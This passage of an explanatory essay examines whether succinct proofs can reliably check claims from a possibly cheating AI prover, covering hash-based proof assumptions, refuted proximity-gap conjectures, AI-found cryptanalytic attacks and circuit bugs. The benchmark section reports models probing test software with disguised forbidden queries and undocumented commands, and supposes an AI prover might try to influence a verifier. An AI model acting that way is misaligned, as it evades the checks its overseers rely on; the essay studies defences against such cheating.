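A further attack followed in August 2026. Many modern systems translate a program into a set of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) shows that if the hash covers only the program, a cheating prover can first prepare an acceptable set of answers and then write a program whose equations fit them. Variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora are vulnerable. Fenzi also proves that the combined system is as sound as the underlying one if the first question comes from a hash of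 the equations themselves.

### Tables that should contain polynomials

In the practical relatives of Kilian's protocol, the prover encodes the record of a computation as polynomials and commits to tables of their values. The assumption about polynomials concerns these tables. All arithmetic is done in a finite field, a number system with q elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

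A Reed–Solomon code is the set of tables made by evaluating each polynomial of degree below k at the same n points. The ratio k/n is the code's rate. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree at most at k − 1 points, so at rate 1/2 any two different tables differ in more than half of their entries. One wrong line in the computation therefore affects a large part of the table.

A dishonest prover can also commit to a table that does not come from a low-degree polynomial, so the verifier needs a low-degree test. The most widely used is FRI, which Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev introduced in 2018. It repeatedly folds the table in half.

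1. The prover splits its polynomial into even and odd powers, f(x) = g(x²) + x·h(x²).
2. The verifier sends a random number z, and the prover commits to the table of g + z·h, which has half the length.
3. They repeat this until only a constant is left.
4. The verifier picks random places in the first table and checks every folding step at those places.

For example, f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³ splits into g(y) = 3 + 2y and h(y) = 5 + 4y. With z = 10, the folded polynomial is 53 + 42y. To check it at y = 1, the verifier looks up f(1) = 14 and f(−1) = −4. Half their sum is g(1) = 5 and half their difference is h(1) = 9, so the folded table should contain 5 + 10 × 9 = 95 at y = 1. This matches 53 + 42. Following one place through all the folding steps counts as one query.

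A cheater starts with a table far from every table in the code and hopes that a lucky z will fold it into a much closer one. By a proximity-gap theorem, if g + z·h is close to the code for more than a certain number a of the q possible values of z, then g and h were already close to the code, and in largely the same places. A table that is far from the code therefore stays far after folding, except with probability about a/q. With tables of n = 2²⁰ entries and a field of q = 2¹²⁰ elements, this probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if a is about n and 2⁻⁸⁰ if a is about n², ignoring constant factors.

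### How much one query is worth

The distance between two tables is the share of entries in which they differ. If a table is at distance γ from the code, one query fails to detect this with probability 1 − γ, and t queries all fail with probability (1 − γ)ᵗ. A larger γ means fewer queries, but the analyst may only use a γ for which a proximity gap holds. Beyond that range, folding might bring a bad table closer to the code.

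The three values of γ that matter in practice are the unique-decoding radius, the Johnson radius and capacity. When γ is below the unique-decoding radius, at most one table in the code is within distance γ of any given table. Below the Johnson radius, there may be a small number of such tables. Capacity is the natural upper limit, because a polynomial of degree below k can match any k entries of any table, so every table is within distance 1 − k/n of the code. At rate 1/2, counting only the security that comes from the queries, 128 bits require the following numbers of queries.

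| Proximity gap holds up to | γ at rate 1/2 | Chance that one query misses | Bits per query | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-decoding radius | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.415 | 309 |
| Johnson radius | 0.293 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Capacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 128 |

In 2020, researchers proved proximity gaps up to the first two radii and conjectured that they continue up to capacity. In the simplest version of FRI, with a table of 2²⁰ entries, each query adds about 6 kilobytes of hash-tree values to the file. If the conjecture holds, fewer queries are needed, which reduces this part of the file from about 1.6 megabytes to about 0.8. A file with 128 queries would then have 128 bits of security, compared with 64 under the proven bound.

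Much of the industry adopted FRI. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen active or upcoming systems that use it. Most are zkVMs, which produce short proofs that an ordinary program ran correctly.

### The disproofs of November 2025

In November 2025, three groups showed that the conjecture is false in its usual forms. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen refuted a strong version, which also limited how fast the number of exceptional values of z may grow as the radius approaches capacity. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted that conjecture and two related ones behind other low-degree tests. Under one of the two, only a moderate number of tables in the code can lie near any given table, at any radius up to capacity. *When Lists Go Super Saiyan* gives a small, reproducible numerical example of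 this failure.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also refuted a weaker version, which only requires the number of exceptional values to stay below some fixed power of n at each fixed distance from capacity. For every power of n, they found Reed–Solomon codes with more exceptional values than that.

One of their examples has rate 1/16 and tests the Johnson radius, which is 0.75 at that rate. They construct two tables, g and h, that jointly match polynomials in the code in at most 1/8 of their entries, but for nearly every z, g + z·h matches a polynomial in at least 1/4 of its entries. A query that should miss with probability at most 1/8 can therefore miss with probability 1/4, so it provides two bits of security instead of three.

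This example doesn't transfer directly to practical systems, because its field has only about n² elements. For tables of 2²⁰ entries, that is about 2⁴⁰ elements, whereas practical systems often use around 2¹²⁰. In a field that large, n² exceptional values would make up only 2⁻⁸⁰ of the elements. The example also uses specially chosen evaluation points and fields in which 1 + 1 = 0.

A second example, closer to practice, uses a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements and a code of rate just under one half. Two tables at a joint distance of at least 0.504 from the code fold to a table at a distance of at most 0.5 for every z. Over 128 queries, this reduces security by about 1.5 bits.

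No practical attack on a deployed system follows from these results. Ben-Sasson and colleagues attack proof systems only on toy problems. In one, the prover has to assign a number to each point on a closed cycle so that each number is one more than the last, which is impossible because going all the way round must lead back to the starting number. Their cheating strategy needs a table that lies near an enormous number of tables in the code, at least as many as the field has elements. According to the podcast Zero Knowledge, the new results slightly degrade conjectural security.

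Several weaker conjectures have not been disproved. Crites and Stewart propose replacing capacity with the list-decoding capacity bound, the radius beyond which a simple counting argument shows that some tables have too many codewords nearby. At rate 1/2 over a field of 2¹²⁰ elements, this radius is about 0.492. Each query would then provide about 0.976 bits of security, so 128 bits would take 132 queries instead of 128. Ben-Sasson and colleagues suggest that their own weaker version of the conjecture may still hold for fields with a prime number of elements, or for well-chosen evaluation points in other fields.

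*Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved that codes with randomly chosen evaluation points do have proximity gaps up to capacity. FRI can't simply switch to random points, because each folding step needs both x and −x. A proof for the points FRI uses may be far off. Crites and Stewart show that sufficiently strong proximity gaps beyond the Johnson radius would also settle old open questions about how many tables in the code can lie near a given table, as do Ben-Sasson and colleagues.

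### Moving to proven parameters

The Ethereum Foundation has offered the million-dollar Proximity Prize for resolving these questions, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the main challenges. The Foundation is also asking zkVM teams to stop relying on the conjectures. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the Foundation accepts 100 bits of security as an interim target. By the end of 2026 it wants 128 bits of provable security, calculated with a tool called soundcalc, and proof files of at most 300 kilobytes.

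Designers can meet a limit on proof size without the conjecture by having the prover do more computation. At rate 1/16, the proven Johnson bound gives two bits of security per query, so 64 queries give 128 bits, but the tables are eight times as long as at rate 1/2. Newer low-degree tests such as WHIR can also reduce proof size.

In positive results from November 2025, Ben-Sasson and colleagues reduced the number of exceptional values below the Johnson radius from about n² to about n. In the earlier example with 2²⁰ entries, this lowers the chance of a lucky fold from about 2⁻⁸⁰ to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Some systems that previously had to use a smaller radius can now use the Johnson radius with proof. Counting queries still isn't enough, because 256 queries can't give 128 bits of security if folding already fails with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

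AI systems now take part in this work as provers. *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) describes better.codes, a public challenge that the Foundation and two partners opened on 20 August 2026. Participants use their own AI agents to try to raise the proven security of one Reed–Solomon problem, koalaIRS12, towards 128 bits. They submit proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. One program confirms that the submission proves exactly the required theorem, and Lean's small core program checks the proof. Participants can then build on each accepted proof, including new lemmas and results that rule out an approach. The Foundation credits similar open challenges with progress in quantum circuit design, verified circuits and proving speed.

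Like the formal proofs Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, these proofs require no hardness assumption and no trust in the AI agents. The Foundation says that today's 128-bit guarantee holds in full only if the conjectures are true, and each accepted proof would reduce that dependence.

### Cheating without a collision

Suppose an AI system gets a false file accepted by using a program that predicts the questions used to check it. The rewinding procedure for Kilian's protocol would find no conflicting openings, because the system commits to one table and never needs to change it. The procedure would also find none if a prover exploited a failed proximity gap. The table again stays fixed, but its folded version is closer to the code than the designers assumed.

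In both cases the prover breaks none of the hardness assumptions in the soundness theorem. Even if nobody ever found a SHA-256 collision, the file would still be false. The argument that a successful cheat amounts to a cryptanalytic discovery therefore applies to the live protocol with proven parameters, but it applies to a file only if these further assumptions hold. Decades of failed attempts to find collisions are little evidence for these assumptions, because those attempts did not test them. In *How to prove false statements* (2025), Matthew Green warns that idealised models can make cryptographers confident in schemes that are totally insecure.

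The firm can avoid the unproved assumption about polynomials by asking for 256 queries at rate 1/2 and a large enough field. It then relies only on proven results about proximity gaps, which hold whatever the prover's computing power. Extra queries still don't remove the random-oracle assumption. If the firm can stay connected to the AI system, it can run the protocol live and generate the random challenges itself. If it needs a file, it can write the program itself and check that the hash covers the complete statement, including any equations the program generates. These precautions stop the published attacks, but no theorem shows that a real hash function is safe against every other attack of this kind.

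## What AI systems have found when they attack cryptography

No theorem rules out a better attack on a hash function or a lattice, so the firm has to judge from what happens when capable attackers look for one. Until recently, all of those attackers were people. Premise 4 also concerns the AI system itself, and since July 2026 there has been direct evidence of what such systems find when researchers use them to attack cryptographic schemes.

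### An unused symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that ten cryptographers entered in NIST's search for additional quantum-resistant signatures. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was one of nine candidates in the third round. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

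HAWK's security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's public key in effect describes the grid of whole-number points after a secret rotation, and the private key is that rotation. The designers assumed that nobody could work out the rotation from the public key.

Knowing a symmetry of the rotated grid makes this easier. Suppose someone turns a sheet of squared paper through a secret angle. Any mirror line of the turned grid runs along either the sides of the squares or their diagonals, so learning one such line narrows the angle to two possibilities, ignoring quarter turns, which don't change the grid. The squares are visible on paper, but HAWK's attacker sees only a scrambled description of the grid and can't simply read the symmetries off it.

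An automorphism of a lattice is a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself. It is nontrivial if it isn't an obvious symmetry, such as flipping every point through the centre. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, had already proved that an attacker who knows a nontrivial automorphism only has to solve a lattice problem of at most half the size, which would halve HAWK's bits of security. In 2024, another group had found an automorphism that broke the first version of HAWK's hardness assumption, and the HAWK team had amended the assumption. But nobody had shown that an attacker could efficiently find a useful automorphism of HAWK's lattice.

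Claude found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack in three steps:

1. From the public key, the attacker computes a second lattice in which the automorphism appears as a shortest vector.
2. This second lattice is so close to a plain grid that the attacker can find the automorphism by solving shortest-vector problems in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 257 for HAWK-512.
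3. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns the automorphism into the private key.

For HAWK-256, a small challenge version not meant for use, the estimated work falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The researchers' program recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. If that takes three hours, an attack with 2²⁶ times as much work would take the same server about 23,000 years. The estimates fall from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ gates for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. These are drops of 28 and 37 percent in bits of security, though Anthropic describes the result as cutting the key strength in half.

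Breaking HAWK-512 would still be impractical, since 2¹⁰⁸ operations take about two million years at Bernstein and Lange's data-centre rate. But NIST's minimum for its lowest security level is about 2¹⁴³ gates, so HAWK-512 no longer qualifies. The designers could have used larger keys, but Anthropic points out that doubling the key size would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Claude ran as a group of agents with access to published papers and mathematical software. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible. A second agent found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

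Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to the security newsletter Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page confirms the withdrawal.

The AI system continued a search that people had already begun. Van Gent told Leiden University (2026) that, looking back, he and Pulles had been only one modest step away from the attack, so people might well have found the weakness themselves a little later. HAWK is therefore an example of more thorough scrutiny, and only weak evidence that AI systems find things human researchers would not. The attack still weakens the case for treating two years of expert review as strong evidence of security, because the missing step cost about as much as a specialist's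 annual salary.

No widely used proof system relies on lattice isomorphism. Lattice-based ones rely on a different lattice problem, and Straznickas and Weis report that the attack doesn't transfer even to Falcon, a related signature scheme. The result matters more for any future proof system that relies on a recent assumption about a highly symmetric object.

### Ciphers and hash functions

In its second main result, Claude improved an attack on a seven-round version of AES-128. The full cipher encrypts data by applying the same scrambling step, or round, ten times. Cryptanalysts have no useful attack on all ten rounds, so they measure the safety margin by attacking versions with fewer.

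The older attack stores intermediate results in a huge table and looks for matches. At one stage, it tries 256 possible values and looks up each one. Claude devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster (a gain of about 7.6 to 9.6 bits), depending on how one measures running time.

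The attacker still has to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks encrypted under the secret key. At 16 bytes per block, this is about 6 × 10³² bytes, so the attack is impractical even against the weakened cipher.

This also makes the attack hard to check. Claude took about a week to find it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Anthropic notes that the researchers weren't experts in cryptography. A HAWK key, by contrast, takes a few hours to recover, and anyone can test whether the recovered key works.

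In early runs, Claude reported that AES was too well studied for there to be anything to find, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for ideas worth publishing. An AI system's failure to find an attack may therefore partly reflect how it was prompted. If the firm hears that an AI system tried and failed to break its hash function, it should also ask how hard the system tried.

The same programme produced several smaller results.

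| Target | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA, a cipher for low-power devices | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128, a cipher | 6 of 32 | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical key recovery |
| Poseidon and SHA-1, hash functions | Not specified | Not specified | Less than 10 times faster |
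| Salsa20, a cipher | Not specified | Not specified | Less than 10 times faster |

The LEA result is the most striking of these because it turned an attack that nobody could run into one that a desktop computer can finish. The attack still covers only 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds. When Anthropic announced the result, it had not yet worked out all the details, including why some keys are harder to recover than others.

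Poseidon matters most for proof systems. A SNARK often has to prove that somebody computed a hash correctly, for example when it proves that another proof is valid. SHA-256 shuffles and combines bits, which takes many equations to describe in a finite field. Poseidon uses additions and multiplications in the field, so it needs far fewer. Proofs about it therefore take less computation, but attackers also have cleaner equations to work with. An attack improvement of less than tenfold removes at most about 3.3 bits of security, which is no threat to a system designed with 128.

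The ciphers are only indirectly relevant to the firm's verifier, as tests of the same style of design. Hash functions are easier to attack in one respect, because they have no secret key. The seven-round AES attack needs an enormous number of encryptions from somebody who holds the key, whereas anyone can run a hash function, so a search for collisions is limited only by the attacker's computing power.

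### A benchmark of 191 tasks

When a company publishes its best attacks, readers still don't learn how often its models fail. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests models more systematically, using 191 tasks built from real cryptographic schemes, most of which were entries in four NIST competitions. The schemes include 50 hash functions, along with ciphers, signatures and methods for agreeing on keys. The team includes researchers at ETH Zurich and Anthropic.

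Each model is given a scheme's source code and must write a program that breaks it. A separate process holds the secret keys and answers only the queries that the scheme's security definition allows. The testers then rerun the program against fresh keys, so a model gets no credit for merely describing an attack persuasively. When the task is to tell two cases apart, guessing succeeds half the time, so the program must win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

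The 49 schemes in Tier 1 have known practical breaks. For the 142 in Tier 2, the researchers found no published practical attack that met their time limits, so they also made three weakened versions of each. Each model had two hours and two attempts per task.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, weakest version | Tier 2, strongest weakened version | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
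| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The Tier 1 scores may partly reflect memory, since papers describing those attacks were probably in the training data. In one task, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it knew the scheme was broken but had to work from first principles. Fluri and colleagues therefore looked more closely at AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack recovers a secret reused with several public settings, and it gets harder as the number of settings falls. Two of six models succeeded with 25 settings, using a simpler method than the published one. None succeeded with 15 or 11, which the published method can handle, and none rediscovered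 that method. So the models can do some real cryptanalysis, but here they fell short of the best human work.

The last column of the table needs the most careful reading. The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of these fell to bugs in the submitted code and two to gaps in the written specification. Only two designs were themselves at fault:

- SpoC encrypts messages and protects them against tampering. One version skips an initial scrambling step if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Two models independently noticed that they could ask for one empty message and one short one, combine the answers to learn the scheme's internal state, and run it backwards to get the key.
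- KINDI, a lattice-based method for agreeing on keys, came with a proof that it could safely omit a costly check. The proof relied on a lemma that only one ciphertext leads to any given key. Claude Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key, and used this to recover the secret.

As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported either flaw before. Both can be shown with short arguments that a careful reader could have found, but few people had a reason to read the schemes carefully once they were no longer under consideration.

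More time mostly helped the models finish attacks they had already started. Mythos 5 broke 42 of the Tier 1 schemes when given two hours and 47 when given 16, including SIKE, which it broke after 8.9 hours using the attack Castryck and Decru had published. In the longer run it also solved 57 Tier 2 tasks that it had not solved in the shorter one, and it had already found the weakness in about 49 of those. Among older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the Tier 1 schemes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine.

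For hash-based proof systems, the results are mildly reassuring. No model found a design flaw in a full-strength Tier 2 hash function, and the two that were broken, Twister and Blender, were broken because of coding errors. But the benchmark leaves out SHA-256 and the winner of NIST's SHA-3 competition, and 16 hours is much less than the 60 hours the attack on HAWK took.

The benchmark also provides some evidence about premise 3. When a full-strength scheme seemed secure, most models spent their remaining time probing the testing software, for example by disguising forbidden queries or looking for undocumented commands. In one such probe, GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of scripted sessions. None of these probes reached the secret keys, which were kept separate from the model. An AI prover that can't find a collision may likewise look for another way to influence the firm's verifier, even if nobody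 told it to.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice-based standard for signatures, both use lattices made of regular blocks. The cr.yp.to blog quotes the official analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, as saying that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". That observation had supported the designers' decision to ignore the blocks when estimating security.

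On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices with results from unreleased Claude models. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the main paper gives a quantum algorithm for variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. In these problems, an attacker must recover a secret from structured equations with small random errors. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on problems of this type. When the lattices are enlarged in one particular way, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the size but far more slowly than an exponential.

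Such an algorithm can be a major discovery and still be useless against a real key. Suppose, for example, that it takes 2 to the power (log n)³ steps for a lattice of dimension n, and the best older attack takes 2 to the power 0.3n.

| Dimension n | New algorithm | Older attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2⁷²⁹ | 2¹⁵⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2³⁰⁷ |
| 8,192 | 2²¹⁹⁷ | 2²⁴⁵⁸ |
| 1,048,576 | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | about 2³¹⁴⁵⁷³ |

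The new algorithm overtakes the older attack only at a dimension of about 7,000. ML-KEM uses dimensions between 512 and 1,024, where the older attack takes much less computation but is still infeasible. The real algorithm has a different formula, but the comparison is similar. Root.cz reports that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

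This estimate comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes as a panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions. Several of them had seen the results beforehand. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* summarises the group's assessment that, if the standards were enlarged in the relevant way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expects improvements to the attack soon, and considers it an open question whether they could ever make the actual standards easier to break.

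Nobody can test the algorithm by running it, because no quantum computer is close to large enough. Anthropic published Lean proofs of the main claims, which reduces the risk of a mistake like the one that invalidated the 2024 lattice attack. Lean can verify that an algorithm meets a stated bound, but people still have to decide what the bound means for a standard.

In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the other three papers, by contrast, raise its confidence in unstructured lattices, which have no regular blocks and therefore need larger keys and more computation. The company still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes available, but says the main result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

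These papers affect lattice-based proof systems, most of which use structured lattices to keep proofs short. The attack needs a quantum computer, so an AI prover on ordinary hardware can't use it to cheat, at any key size. A designer who wants a lattice-based proof to stay convincing for fifty years now has more reason to use an unstructured lattice, even though the proofs would be longer. The results don't affect hash-based systems. Systems based on discrete logarithms or pairings aren't a safer alternative, because Shor's algorithm would break them on a large quantum computer.

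### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, two companies had announced a result about a much more general assumption. The problem 3-SAT is to assign true or false to each of n variables so that a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, all hold. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power δn steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Researchers have used this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard.

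OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its internal models had refuted the hypothesis. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model's algorithm counts the solutions of such formulas in subexponential time, and that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. Anthropic says that its model also found the core algorithm without human input, on 16 October.

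Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to help organise an independent review but stressed that their involvement doesn't certify the result. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper but still refutes the hypothesis. By late November, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described a simpler refutation. Two separate machine-checked proofs make an error less likely, but the refutation remains unconfirmed until the reviewers report.

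Even if the result is correct, it doesn't show that P = NP, and it poses no direct threat to the firm's hash function. An algorithm that solves formulas with n variables in 2 to the power n/√(log n) steps is subexponential, but it can still be far too slow to find collisions. If a formula that describes a SHA-256 collision has 100,000 variables, √(log n) is about 4.1 and the algorithm takes about 2²⁴⁵⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the general method for finding collisions. Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected any cryptosystems, and Tamindir, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had checked and was reasonably sure that it broke none.

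Some researchers have already tried to build on the result. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack on structured lattices that runs on an ordinary computer, unlike Anthropic's quantum algorithm. The paper lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The attack depends on a theorem assumed from the preprints on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms, and it applies only to certain kinds of secret and error. The paper does not claim a practical attack. According to the paper, the method would start to outperform other methods only at astronomical sizes.

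A similar claim about discrete logarithms is also unconfirmed. 菅野's *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?") discusses a paper of 24 November 2026 that claims a deterministic subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms. If such a result held for elliptic curves at the sizes used in practice, it would undermine proof systems based on discrete logarithms and pairings, even against an AI prover without a quantum computer. But a subexponential algorithm doesn't necessarily take fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps that the best known attack needs on a 256-bit curve.

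The refutation would matter more as evidence about expert belief. The hypothesis stood for 27 years and most of the field treated it as true, although The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes Williams as a longtime sceptic. If AI systems at two companies overturned it within hours of each other, other assumptions that rest mainly on nobody having found a better algorithm deserve somewhat less confidence than their age suggests.

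### Which assumptions look sturdier

A public-key scheme needs a mathematical operation that anyone can perform but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Few such operations are known, they have a lot of structure, and most have been attacked by only a few specialists. A hash function or symmetric cipher doesn't need a secret way to reverse it, so its designers can use many irregular steps and add more rounds if an attack comes too close. AI attackers will therefore probably make faster progress against public-key schemes than against hash functions and symmetric ciphers.

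The results so far mostly fit this expectation. HAWK and KINDI are public-key schemes, and the lattice papers concern public-key problems. The attacks on AES, LEA and Serpent stop several rounds short of the full ciphers. SpoC is an exception because it is a symmetric scheme that was completely broken, but the flaw was in how it handled empty messages, not in its scrambling step. A protocol that uses a hash function can have a similar flaw.

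This favours hash-based proof systems for the firm, though less than it first seems. Poseidon has more algebraic structure than SHA-256. More importantly, the practical systems also depend on assumptions about polynomials and about replacing the verifier's coins with hashes. Relatively few people have studied these structured mathematical claims, and researchers refuted several in 2025. An AI attacker good at finding overlooked symmetries would have more structure to exploit in them than in SHA-256.

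Other experts stress how little has broken. Mallory Knodel argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) that weakening a hardness assumption isn't the same as breaking a standard that relies on it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only such attempts can justify trusting it. The papers on unstructured lattices support his view, since the work that exposed one weakness also strengthened the case for an alternative.

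Both readings rest on a public record of mostly successful attacks, which doesn't show how many schemes AI systems attacked unsuccessfully. The Free Press Journal's account of the lattice papers calls for companies to share what they tried, what withstood the attempts and how much effort they spent. The firm would find that information as useful as the attacks, because a well-documented failure by a strong AI attacker is the closest available test of premise 4.

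### Combining schemes and replacing them

CIRG advises continuing the move to quantum-resistant cryptography, at the highest security level each application can support. NPR reports that the group also encourages hybrids that "combine schemes based on different mathematical foundations" and systems whose owners can quickly replace a single scheme. It asks NIST to standardise a more diverse set of public-key schemes, even if that means some loss of efficiency.

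The firm's pair of proofs, one hash-based and one lattice-based, is a hybrid because both must pass. The 2026 results suggest that this helps against attacks that exploit structure specific to one kind of object. An attack on the automorphism in HAWK or the block structure in ML-KEM, for example, would leave the hash-based proof intact. But a very fast algorithm for 3-SAT could find false proofs of both kinds.

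A hybrid in this sense is secure as long as either of its schemes is, but some systems combine two schemes without getting that protection. They make a long hash-based proof first, and then use a pairing-based system to produce a very short proof that the long one is valid. The verifier reads only the short proof. A prover that can break either scheme can cheat, by forging the short proof directly or by making an honest short proof about a forged long one.

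Replacing a scheme is easier for proofs than for encryption. Somebody who records an encrypted message today can decrypt it whenever an attack appears. But an attack found in 2030 doesn't invalidate a proof that the firm checked in 2026, provided the firm can show when it received the proof and the prover didn't already know the attack. If the firm has kept the program and data, it can also ask for a new proof under a different scheme. It needs to prepare for this by keeping those records and using a verifier that isn't tied to one hash function.

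## Errors in security proofs, circuits and code

Replacing a scheme does the firm no good if the new verifier has a bug. Premise 5 states that the firm's parameters and code are the ones that the theorem describes, but the theorem is about an ideal verifier in mathematical notation, and the laptop runs a program. Somebody had to design the protocol, prove it secure, translate the statement into equations and write the code that checks them. A mistake at any of these stages can let a false statement through, even if nobody ever finds a hash collision. The mistakes fall into three layers:

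- The published scheme or its security proof can be wrong. The theorem is then false, and even a perfect implementation is unsound.
- The circuit can lack a constraint. In a SNARK, the circuit is the set of equations that encodes the statement, and each equation is a constraint. The verifier checks only that the prover knows values that satisfy the equations, so if some wrong values also satisfy them, it accepts those too.
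- The verifier's code can depart from the protocol, for example by skipping a check.

### A division that never limits the remainder

Suppose a program has to divide 17 by 5. Dividing inside a circuit takes many equations, so designers usually have the prover do the division outside the circuit and supply the quotient q and the remainder r. The circuit then only checks that 17 = 5q + r. An honest prover supplies q = 3 and r = 2, but q = 2 and r = 7 also satisfy the equation, as do q = 0 and r = 17, because nothing requires r to be less than 5.

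Finite fields make this worse because a prover can pick any quotient and compute a remainder that passes the check. In a field of 101 elements, where numbers that differ by a multiple of 101 count as equal, q = 50 and r = 70 pass, since 5 × 50 + 70 = 320 = 3 × 101 + 17.

Even if the circuit limits r to the numbers from 0 to 4, the quotient 64 passes with r = 0, because 5 × 64 is also 320. The circuit also has to limit q to at most 19, so that 5q + r stays below 101 and can't wrap around. With both limits, q = 3 and r = 2 is the only solution.

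Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the missing limits. The honest prover's software always computes 3 and 2, so the verifier accepts and the test passes. To find the bug, a tester has to supply wrong values on purpose.

A zkVM has one circuit for all of a processor's instructions, so a bug like this in its division instruction would affect every program that divides. The firm's repayment rate is one number divided by another, so the AI system could use the bug to prove any rate it chose, even if the firm wrote the analysis program and understood every line.

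### 141 known vulnerabilities

Missing constraints are by far the most common recorded error. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems from audit reports, public disclosures and bug trackers between 2018 and 2024.

| Where the error was | Vulnerabilities | Threatened soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 99 | 94 |
| Compilers that turn circuits into equations | 6 | 2 |
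| Code of the proof system, including the verifier | 23 | 17 |
| Application code around the proof system | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

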